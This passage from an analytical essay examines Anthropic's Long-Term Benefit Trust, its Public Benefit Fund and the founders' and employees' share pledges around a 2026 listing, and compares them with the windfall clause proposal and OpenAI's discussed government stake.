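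In the essay, the critic also worried that investors might be able to control the trustees through a clause that lets the company and some shareholders enforce the trust agreement. In a follow-up about the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the critic was partly reassured after hearing from an independent person that such clauses are normal in Delaware and apply only if the Trust breaks its own rules. That explanation makes sense for a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to take the trustees to court.

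Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret for three years. On 22 October 2026, four days before the company filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque. Anthropic published the agreement with the prospectus, along with an agreement among the founders. This answered the complaint about secrecy, but only when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Until then, the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists, could not read the terms, although investors in earlier rounds presumably could.

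The published agreement limits who can enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a full year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The founders' Class F share and any shares owned by the trustees do not count towards the total. About a third of Anthropic's stock is non-voting Class N, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. A tenth of them would have cost about $100 billion at the offer price. Very few investors could afford that alone, though several large funds might be able to together.

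The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting this requirement. This helps if a trustee ignores the rules, but helps less if the trustees, the company and its founders all neglect the mission. A shareholder with a smaller stake may have other legal remedies against Anthropic, but cannot sue to enforce the trust agreement.

### Slow appointments and a lost majority

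Another complaint was that the Trust did not use the power it had. The follow-up essay noted that the trustees had not replaced Luke Muehlhauser, who had left the board. Appointments later sped up. By October 2026, the Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, who joined in April 2026.

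The trustees lost their majority soon afterwards. Jay Kreps, who held the fourth Trust seat, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty when loops wrote about it on 7 October. The board then had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter in force at the time, a chief executive who was also a director could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided a dispute between the two groups.

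The loss of power was not permanent, because the trustees could have restored their majority by electing one more director. They may have been looking for someone with relevant experience and no conflict of interest (Kreps may have left because of one). But they left the seat empty for more than four months while the company prepared its listing and a new charter. If the trustees had expected an imminent conflict with management, they would probably have filled it sooner.

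Of the Trust's five first members, only Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative was still a trustee at the time of the listing. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trustees appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic presented the appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by October. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Anthropic emphasized his work during the 2008 financial crisis, which is relevant because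 the trust may have to act in an emergency. The latest member is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on national security (Kahn, 2026). The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus.

The trustees are distinguished people whose reputations do not depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to disagree with its founders. But since Christiano left, none of them has been a specialist in making advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can judge a chief executive's honesty without a background in machine learning, but they may well need one to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. For that they would have to rely on advice, and although they can hire or consult experts, much of the advice would come from the company they are supposed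 to check.

### Has the Trust changed a decision?

The board's composition is the clearest evidence of the Trust's influence. Without the Trust, shareholders would have chosen all the directors. Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the Trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. But it is hard to tell whether shareholders would have chosen very different people, since a former White House official and the heads of large companies would be conventional choices for the board of almost any big technology company.

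The trustees also have one power that applies more directly to Anthropic's models. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and another senior officer usually decide whether a risk assessment, known as a Risk Report, is adequate. But according to Sharma, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report before the company goes ahead.

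This could become an important veto, because a company in a close race will often be tempted to argue that its rivals would build the same thing anyway. However, the Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own policy, so the company can revise it more easily than it can change the Trust's right to elect directors.

The trustees are not publicly known to have refused to approve a Risk Report, removed a director or forced Anthropic to delay a model. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice. The lack of a similar case at Anthropic is only weak evidence that the Trust is powerless, since the trustees may have persuaded directors in private or never disagreed with management.

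## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's directors, but they have no money to give away. Anthropic has instead put a block of its own shares into a new subsidiary, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (the Fund), and its co-founders and many of its employees have promised to donate some of theirs. The company says these shares total roughly 20 percent of all its shares. The largest part is the founders' pledges, which they can withdraw.

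### The Fund's terms

Anthropic announced the Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Fund starts with 5 percent of the company's shares. The board may add another 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

The first 5 percent came to 846.8 million shares, based on the share count at the end of June. Lichtenberg reports that they are non-voting Class N shares, which would generally become voting shares if the Fund sold them to an outsider. The listing diluted all existing shareholders, reducing the Fund's stake to about 4.7 percent. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the Fund's shares were worth about $74 billion.

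Anthropic made the first 5 percent subject to a stockholder vote. It does not seem to have publicized the result, but Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus shows the shares as contributed, so stockholders presumably approved.

Anthropic says the Fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers whose jobs AI disrupts. If the Fund could sell its whole holding at $87.64 a share and divided the money among 10 million such workers, each would get a one-time payment of about $7,400. A sale that large would probably push the price down, since it would involve three-quarters as many shares as Anthropic's public offering.

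Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It can still fund political activity in other ways, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Work that has both public benefit and commercial value, such as safety research and discounts on Claude for nonprofits, will stay inside the company. Some projects will be hard to assign to either the company or the Fund. In June, before the Fund existed, Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that sends early-career workers to nonprofits to help them use AI. The fellowship benefits the nonprofits, but it may also bring Anthropic customers.

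### Two readings of the growth rule

Anthropic did not disclose the baseline in its announcement. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price. If so, the board could add the first 2 percent at about $124.50 a share. The price reached $114.99 on the first day of trading. It is unclear from the public terms whether a brief peak above $124.50 would count.

Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion. If that valuation had been the baseline, the offer price would have passed the first step, and the board could have given the Fund another 2 percent, worth about $30 billion, on the day of the listing.

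Anthropic also left the later steps unclear. As The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written analysis, points out, the rule has two readings. If the steps compound, each one requires the company to grow by half from the previous step, so the first three would come at about $124.50, $187 and $280 a share. If the steps are fixed, each one requires an increase of half the original baseline, and the first three would come at $124.50, $166 and $207.50. With *V* for the company's value and *B* for the baseline, the number of steps is:

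*compounding steps = ln(V ÷ B) ÷ ln(1.5), rounded down*

*fixed steps = (V ÷ B − 1) ÷ 0.5, rounded down*

The Fund's maximum stake is 5 percent plus 2 percent for each step.

| Company value | Multiple of the baseline | Maximum stake, compounding steps | Maximum stake, fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.25 trillion | 1.5 | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| $3 trillion | 2 | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| $15 trillion | 10 | 15 percent | 41 percent |
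| $37.5 trillion | 25 | 19 percent | 101 percent |
| $150 trillion | 100 | 27 percent | 401 percent |

Anthropic's wording is ambiguous, but compounding is the more plausible reading unless Anthropic meant fixed steps with a maximum it has not announced. Without a maximum, fixed steps would give the Fund the entire company at about 25 times the baseline, which Anthropic can hardly have intended. The phrase "above a set baseline" does fit fixed steps slightly better, because it suggests measuring every increase from the same starting point. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the milestones in the coming months.

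On either reading, the percentages in the table are the most the Fund could receive, before dilution and the Fund's own sales and gifts.

The board's discretion is a bigger uncertainty. At a company value of $15 trillion, each extra 2 percent would be worth $300 billion, and the directors would have no obligation to give it. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant may be worth less, but it is a right the Foundation already holds. The first 5 percent was also the easiest for Anthropic to give. Investors who bought shares in the offering knew about it and could allow for it in the price, so earlier owners bore most of the cost. Later additions would come partly at the expense of public shareholders, who might object.

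### A subsidiary instead of a charity

Anthropic set up the Fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it owns outright, rather than as a 501(c)(3), the usual form for an American charity. It wanted to be able to switch between forms of giving. This is a reasonable aim, especially for direct payments. A charity generally has to show that the people it helps are in need or that its help serves some other charitable purpose, so it might struggle to justify paying every member of a profession that AI had disrupted, including those with plenty of savings.

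But this form of ownership makes the Fund's 5 percent very different from the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent. Suppose Tern, the imaginary company with 100 shares, had put 25 of them into a subsidiary instead of giving them to a charity. When Tern paid out $1 billion, $250 million would go to the subsidiary. Tern owns the subsidiary, so that money would still belong to Tern, and indirectly to the investors who own the other 75 shares. The investors would lose it only when the subsidiary gave it to someone else.

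Similarly, no outsider has yet gained anything from the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Fund. If an independent charity held those shares, its own directors would have a legal duty to use the shares for its purpose. They could sell some when the charity needed money and complain if Anthropic treated it badly. The Fund has no separate owner who could insist on a payment, and anyone who bought Anthropic would acquire the Fund too. The announcement also does not rule out Anthropic taking the shares back.

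The Fund also has no minimum spending rate. If the 5 percent rule for private foundations applied to it, it would have to spend about $3.7 billion a year. According to Canelakes, as of late November Anthropic had not announced when the Fund would begin making payments.

Anthropic has also not announced who will decide how the Fund spends its money. Unless it gives that power to someone else, the decision will ultimately rest with Anthropic's board. The Trust's influence over the board offers some protection, since directors who care about the mission could spend the Fund's money generously. But that spending would be voluntary, and a later board could choose differently.

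The public may find it difficult to judge those choices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites AP reporting that LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told AP that outsiders may struggle to tell how much good the Fund does if it spends money in ways that charities normally don't. Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report, which could make up for much of this if it lists recipients and amounts.

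### The co-founders' 80 percent

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the co-founders own about 1.69 billion shares between them, so the pledges cover about 1.35 billion. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price. The founders would keep shares worth about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average.

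The founders' pledges are not legally binding. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

Two things suggest the founders will give a good deal. Pollard recounts that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, got to know each other as doctoral students while discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. A founder also needs to keep only 2 percent of the Class A shares they owned at the listing to retain a say over the founders' special voting share, so they could give away 80 percent and lose very little power.

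Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, expects AI's new donors to feel more urgency than their predecessors, but told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders also can't sell most of their shares yet. They agreed to a lockup of up to a year from 18 November 2026, although they may be able to sell some after about six months.

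The founders could fulfil the pledge by giving to private foundations or to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to spend the money. A founder could therefore give away 80 percent on schedule and still have a large say in where the money goes, possibly for decades.

### Employees' gifts and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program that matches their donations of shares. The company adds three Class N shares for each share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share that a newer employee pledges.

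TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to 1, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock came from longer-serving employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time of the listing. If half of them made all the pledges, they pledged an average of nearly $9 million each.

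The match also costs other shareholders something. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or 3 percent of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic disclosed a non-cash charitable expense, meaning one paid in something other than money, such as its own shares, to prospective investors before the offering. Much of the expense probably came from the match, because moving shares into a subsidiary would not normally count as an expense until the subsidiary gave them away.

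This money should reach charities sooner than the founders' will, but not immediately. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds (DAFs), which have no annual spending requirement. Donors can't take back shares they give to a DAF, but a working charity might wait years for the proceeds.

The match is firmer than the founders' pledges because Anthropic set out the terms in plan documents filed with the prospectus. An employee who met the conditions would probably have a contractual claim to the matching gift. It is less clear whether employees can withdraw a pledge before they hand over the shares.

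### How Anthropic reaches 20 percent

When it announced the Fund, Anthropic said that roughly 20 percent of its shares would go to the public good, not counting any later additions to the Fund. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) and EconoTimes both report that this includes the co-founders' and employees' pledges. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares at the end of June, which gives an approximate breakdown:

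| Source | Shares | Percentage of the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fund | 847 million | 5.0 | Transferred, but to a company that Anthropic owns |
| Co-founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | 8.0 | Stated intention, which they can revoke |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | 1.4 | Pledged, with terms for withdrawal unclear |
| Anthropic's match | 560 million | 3.3 | Promised in plan documents |
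| Total | 3.0 billion | 17.7 | |

The total is a little under 20 percent. Anthropic may have rounded up, or TechCrunch's estimate of the employees' pledges may be too low. If employees had pledged about 50 percent more than that, the extra shares and the match on them would bring the total to 20 percent.

Anthropic's figure would fall from 20 percent to about 12 percent without the founders' revocable pledges, and to about 7 percent without the Fund as well. The remaining 7 percent is the most likely to go to independent charities, whatever Anthropic's board later decides.

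The total does not appear to include gifts by outside investors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic and fund much of the grantmaking by the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They have not disclosed the nonprofit's name or how many shares it received.

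## The windfall clause

Anthropic's co-founders can revoke their pledges, and its board decides whether the Fund ever receives more than its first 5 percent. A company that signed a windfall clause would instead bind itself by contract, years before it earned any extraordinary profits, to give away a rising share of them. O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford set out the idea in full in 2020, with OpenAI among their funders. They offered it as a starting point for debate and wrote that they were "not very confident" companies ought to adopt it.

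### Who signs and who receives the money

Any organization could sign a windfall clause if it builds or uses AI capable of earning a windfall, or is trying to. In principle that includes universities and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies, which lead the field and whose directors owe duties to shareholders. The other party to the contract is a distributor, a separate body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on.

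In a shorter conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits a company "could not earn without achieving fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. The full proposal suggests a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1 percent of gross world product.

The proposal doesn't settle who would distribute the money but sketches some candidates. One is a fund whose managers, experts in fields such as public health and economics, would look for the projects that do the most good per dollar. Another is a Windfall Trust, which would have every living person (or perhaps every adult) as an equal beneficiary. It could pay out cash or invest for later generations, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. A third is a fund that would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and hunger. The expert fund would probably do more good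 per dollar than equal cash payments, since some health programs seem to help poor people more than the same amount of cash does. But people might well trust an equal payment more than a committee's choices.

### How much a company would owe

The schedule works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of a company's annual pre-tax profit that falls within its band. Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these thresholds:

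| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Share of that band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Up to $120 billion | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | Above $12 trillion | 50 percent |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2 trillion in a year, or about 1.7 percent of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $800 billion, which is $160 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, or 8.5 percent of its profit.

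If a Windfall Trust divided that equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $21. This would do little for an accountant in Ohio who had lost a job to AI. If it all went to the poorest tenth of humanity instead, each person would get about $210, which would matter a great deal more.

O'Keefe and colleagues chose the 1 percent rate because it is close to what large American companies already give to charity. Payments in that band would be small, but they would give the distributor some practice and make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant the promise to be binding. When they wrote the proposal, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. A few technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, have since passed the 0.1 percent threshold. A company with $150 billion in profit would owe $300 million.

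O'Keefe and colleagues tied the thresholds to gross world product so that they would rise as the economy grew. If AI doubled the size of the world economy, the company earning $2 trillion would drop below the 1 percent threshold and owe only $17.6 billion. The choice of how to measure gross world product affects the bill almost as much. The $120 trillion figure is calculated by converting every country's output at market exchange rates. Economists often adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises the total above $200 trillion and would cut the company's bill to about $18 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues expected few costly disputes about gross world product, but a contract would have to specify which measure to use.

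The schedule also applies to each company separately. The clause is meant for a world with one or two dominant companies. A single company that earned $5.4 trillion would owe about $851 billion. If five companies split that profit equally, they would owe $48 billion in total, because none of them would reach the 20 percent band.

### Why a company has to sign early, and whether it may

Companies have to make the promise before anyone knows which of them will win, because its expected cost is low only while success looks unlikely. A company that already expects trillions of dollars in profits has much more to lose by signing. It also has the money to lobby against a tax or any other measure governments might try instead.

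The legal case for the clause also depends on early signing. The business judgment rule protects most corporate gifts, but Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7 percent of the company's net income or at least 15 percent. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case in which a court had struck down a corporate gift.

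*The Windfall Clause* argues that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs, even though a later payment of hundreds of billions of dollars might look unreasonable. It compares the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, but that doesn't make the original grant excessive.

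"The Windfall Clause" illustrates how low the expected cost could be with a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. The paper estimates the present cost of the company's promise at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. This estimate reduces each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay. The usual way to apply a 10 percent discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.1 billion, still a modest sum for a large company.

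The argument is weaker for a leading AI company today. If such a company had a 10 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 2036 onwards, and gross world product stayed the same, the expected cost of signing would be about $72 billion at the same discount rate. That is nearly 5 percent of Anthropic's value at its offer price, and directors could not easily defend it as a routine gift. Anthropic and OpenAI could defend it more easily than an ordinary company because they are public benefit corporations. The board of an ordinary company such as Meta would have to show that the goodwill was worth the money.

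Shareholders who objected would normally have to sue within about three years of the signing. Delaware courts do not treat each later payment under a contract as a new wrong, so a clause signed long before any windfall would probably be safe from challenge by the time the company had to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. They also looked briefly at Chinese law, which encourages companies to "bear social responsibilities", but none of them was an expert in it.

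### What a company might gain

A company that signs a windfall clause could hope for goodwill from customers, easier hiring and less trouble from governments. These benefits would start when it signed, and the payments would come much later, if at all. But customers may not care much about a promise that will probably never cost the company anything.

On hiring, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. The two groups may differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that a company could improve its reputation and then cut pay. AI researchers also often own shares in their employer, and the clause would make those shares less valuable. But about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching program, so a credible promise to donate windfall profits might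 attract some people.

The political argument has a precedent in Union Minière, a mining company that made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined, not wanting to draw attention to the company's profits.

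A windfall clause might not satisfy the company's own government either. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so under an equal Windfall Trust, Americans would receive about $7 billion of the $170.8 billion in the example. The 21 percent federal corporate tax would raise $420 billion if applied to the whole $2 trillion. A government that wanted more of the company's money would have little reason to accept the clause instead of taxing the company more. The clause might be better protection abroad, where governments could not tax most of the profit.

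### A model of the race

Companies that agree to share windfall profits may also race less recklessly to develop AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this idea in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a clause to an existing mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, each company has a level of capability, which determines how fast it can develop transformative AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down by the same amount. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its level of safety, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. "Enmity" measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses:

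*safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The clause has two further numbers, the share of the prize that the winner pledges and how much companies dislike the donations on the same scale from 0 to 1. It lowers enmity because a loser now gets something it values:

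*new enmity = enmity × (1 − pledge) ÷ (1 − pledge × dislike of donations)*

If the companies pledge half the prize and rate their dislike of the donations at 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. If an outright win without disaster is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.47. The winner gains despite giving away half the prize because disaster is much less likely.

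The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks signing alone. Bova and colleagues first have the companies decide whether to sign before they know their capabilities. In their standard case of two companies with enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as their dislike of the donations is no higher than about 0.4. Companies accept donations they dislike more when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors.

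In a second version, the companies decide after learning each other's capabilities. Bova and colleagues find that they can often still agree on a clause, and conclude that companies that signed early would rarely want to withdraw. That conclusion seems too optimistic about the leader. A company that is far enough ahead can maintain full safety without the clause, so the clause only costs it money. In the standard case, with a full pledge and a dislike of 0.4, the leader does better without the clause whenever it would have chosen a safety level above 0.6 anyway. Under the model's assumptions about how capabilities vary, that happens about 72 percent of the time. Even with a dislike of only 0.1, the figure is about 60 percent. In the model, then, companies have a good reason to sign early, but the leader may have to be held to the contract afterwards.

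The encouraging results also depend on everyone signing and then paying. If one company or government refused, the clause would not take effect. In the model, there is a single winner and a disaster hurts all competitors equally. But a company that thought its own system was safe, or expected to survive a disaster better than its rivals, would have less reason to join.

### Hiding or moving the profit

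A company could reduce its payments by reporting less profit. If a company in the 20 percent band spends another dollar on research, its profit falls by a dollar and its donation by 20 cents, so the research costs its owners only 80 cents. Earning more never makes a company poorer under the schedule, but spending does become more attractive. A company that kept reinvesting could become very valuable and owe almost nothing for years. If the investments paid off, it would owe more later, so the payments might only be delayed. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized that the accounting rules needed more work, partly because they did not want to penalize sensible reinvestment.

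"The Windfall Clause" also considers basing payments on a company's market value, which managers would find hard to push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe a large sum in a year when it had no profit.

They have firmer answers to some other tricks. The contract could count the profits of all subsidiaries, wherever they earned them, so moving money between them would not reduce the payment. A company cannot lawfully pay dividends from money it owes to someone else. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would also count as profit. But the clause binds a company and not its engineers, who could leave and build the next system elsewhere, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A powerful company might also refuse to pay, and the online essay *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory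 remedy for that.

### The cost of signing alone

An investor choosing between two similar companies would prefer the one that had not promised to give its profits away. The clause could therefore help the less generous company win. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the project may not be worth pursuing if such perverse incentives are unavoidable.

Their best answer is to pay the distributor in shares. The company could then sell new investors a class of stock with a stronger claim on windfall profits than the distributor's, so the clause would not reduce those investors' returns. Most of the cost would fall on existing shareholders, including the founders and employees whose support the company would need to sign the clause. The company might also have to amend its charter.

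Bova's all-or-nothing rule avoids the problem in a different way, but would be hard to use because American and Chinese companies would all have to sign, as would any serious competitor that appeared later. A clause covering a few leading companies would be easier to arrange, and investors might tolerate the cost. Anthropic's buyers accepted a 5 percent Fund that could grow, though Anthropic still owns it.

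### Who would control the donations

Another online essay, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could intensify the AI race. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company and the clause takes half of its profits. The founder's personal share falls from 10 percent of profits to 5 percent, but if management chooses where the donations go, the founder may also direct the donated half. Many rich people care more about their political causes than about luxuries. For them, the clause would make winning more attractive and losing to a rival with opposite politics worse.

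This objection also undermines the race model, which assumes that winners and losers dislike the donations equally. If the winner values them as much as its own money and the loser resents them as much as the rival's profits, enmity does not fall and the clause has no effect on safety.

One commenter replied that the distributors in the 2020 proposal appear to be independent of the company. The critic answered that managers would still have a lot of influence over how the company set up its distributor, and suggested naming the beneficiaries in advance, such as the US government or everyone in equal shares. If every company named the same beneficiaries, a chief executive would care less about which company won. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer something like the Windfall Trust to a fund with broad discretion.

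### Taxing the windfall instead

A tax has advantages over the clause because it applies to every company in a country, whether or not the company agrees, and because elected governments decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and describe the clause as an addition to taxation.

They argued for having both mainly on international grounds. Most of the tax on an American company's profits would benefit Americans, while a clause could pay people anywhere, including those in poor countries whose exports AI had made worthless. They also thought a company was more likely to sign voluntarily than governments were to agree on a global tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly presents the clause as a middle way, noting concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits. The international argument is strong, but the political one has weakened, since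 neither a global tax nor a signed clause has appeared.

The clause could also conflict with taxes. It applies to profit before tax, and American companies can usually deduct donations only up to 10 percent of their taxable income. A company in the top band that also faced a 60 percent tax could owe about $1.04 on each extra dollar of profit, with 50 cents going to the distributor and 54 cents to tax. The critic who raised this problem called it trivial and suggested calculating the donation after tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide when a tax was good enough to replace the clause.

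### Signatories and successors

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a binding windfall clause. A critic commenting on a 2023 essay about chief executives said they knew of no company that had signed one and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money.

OpenAI and Anthropic have instead adopted something close to one of the variations in the 2020 proposal, in which a company creates shares for a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a set level. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant depends on the share price, and Anthropic's board may add to the Fund as the company's value rises. Neither arrangement refers to gross world product or pays a distributor independent of the company.

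The idea of an equal trust for everyone has also outlasted the original proposal. A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust now works on ways to share the wealth from AI and support people who lose their jobs to it. It still needs a source of money, which the original clause was supposed to provide.

Public wealth funds are an alternative that would not have to wait for a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed a version in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to everyone and perhaps let them vote. They did not expect an AI company to give the shares away, and they thought the plan would be expensive and that company boards would resist it.

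### OpenAI's talks about a 5 percent government stake

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). OpenAI wanted other leading American AI companies to contribute similar stakes to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and describes the shares as a donation that would cost taxpayers nothing.

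The talks had reportedly gone on for more than a year, but The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described them as still at a "conceptual" stage. The plan would probably need Congress's approval. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would take part, and no agreement is publicly known.

OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $125 per American if divided equally. That is the value of the shares, not a yearly payment, and the shares would produce no income until OpenAI paid dividends. But the stake would grow with the company, and it would not depend on any single company reaching 1 percent of gross world product. People outside the United States would get nothing, although including them was one of the main reasons for the windfall clause.

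Critics have attacked both the size of the stake and the incentives it would create. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer either rests on hype about AI's profits or falls far short of covering the damage. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. In late June, days before the Axios report, OpenAI had delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 because the White House, citing national security, asked it to. If the government had owned 5 percent of the company, the request would have reduced the value of its own shares.

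Putting the shares beyond the control of the officials who regulate AI would reduce the conflict. Axios mentions Trump accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children, as one possible way to hold them. Voters who owned the shares could still press the government to regulate the company lightly, much as Alaskans have an interest in oil production.

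## What each arrangement would pay at very high company values

How much each arrangement reserves for charity or the public depends heavily on how valuable the company becomes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both passed $1 trillion. Zinner reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, which makes the company worth about $1.6 trillion. OpenAI raised money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI raises $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion private valuation* (2026), which relays a social media post. Sam Altman had outcomes on the scale of $100 trillion in mind when he argued for a cap, though a company value that high is much harder to imagine, since the whole world economy produces about $120 trillion a year.

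### From $1 trillion to $100 trillion

A comparison needs a number of assumptions, and some of them are generous. The most generous is that everyone keeps every promise.

- A company's value equals the total it pays to everyone with a claim on its profits, charities included. It pays the whole sum at once, as Tern did, and taxes don't reduce it.
- The company is worth 25 times its annual profit before tax. This affects only the windfall clause.
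- Gross world product stays at $120 trillion.
- OpenAI's old caps add up to $275 billion, the figure David Schizer gave in the Musk trial. The nonprofit receives nothing until OpenAI has paid that much, and everything afterwards.
- The OpenAI Foundation keeps its 26 percent. Its warrant covers 13 percent of the company, pays out only above ten times the 2025 share price, and needs no cash to settle.
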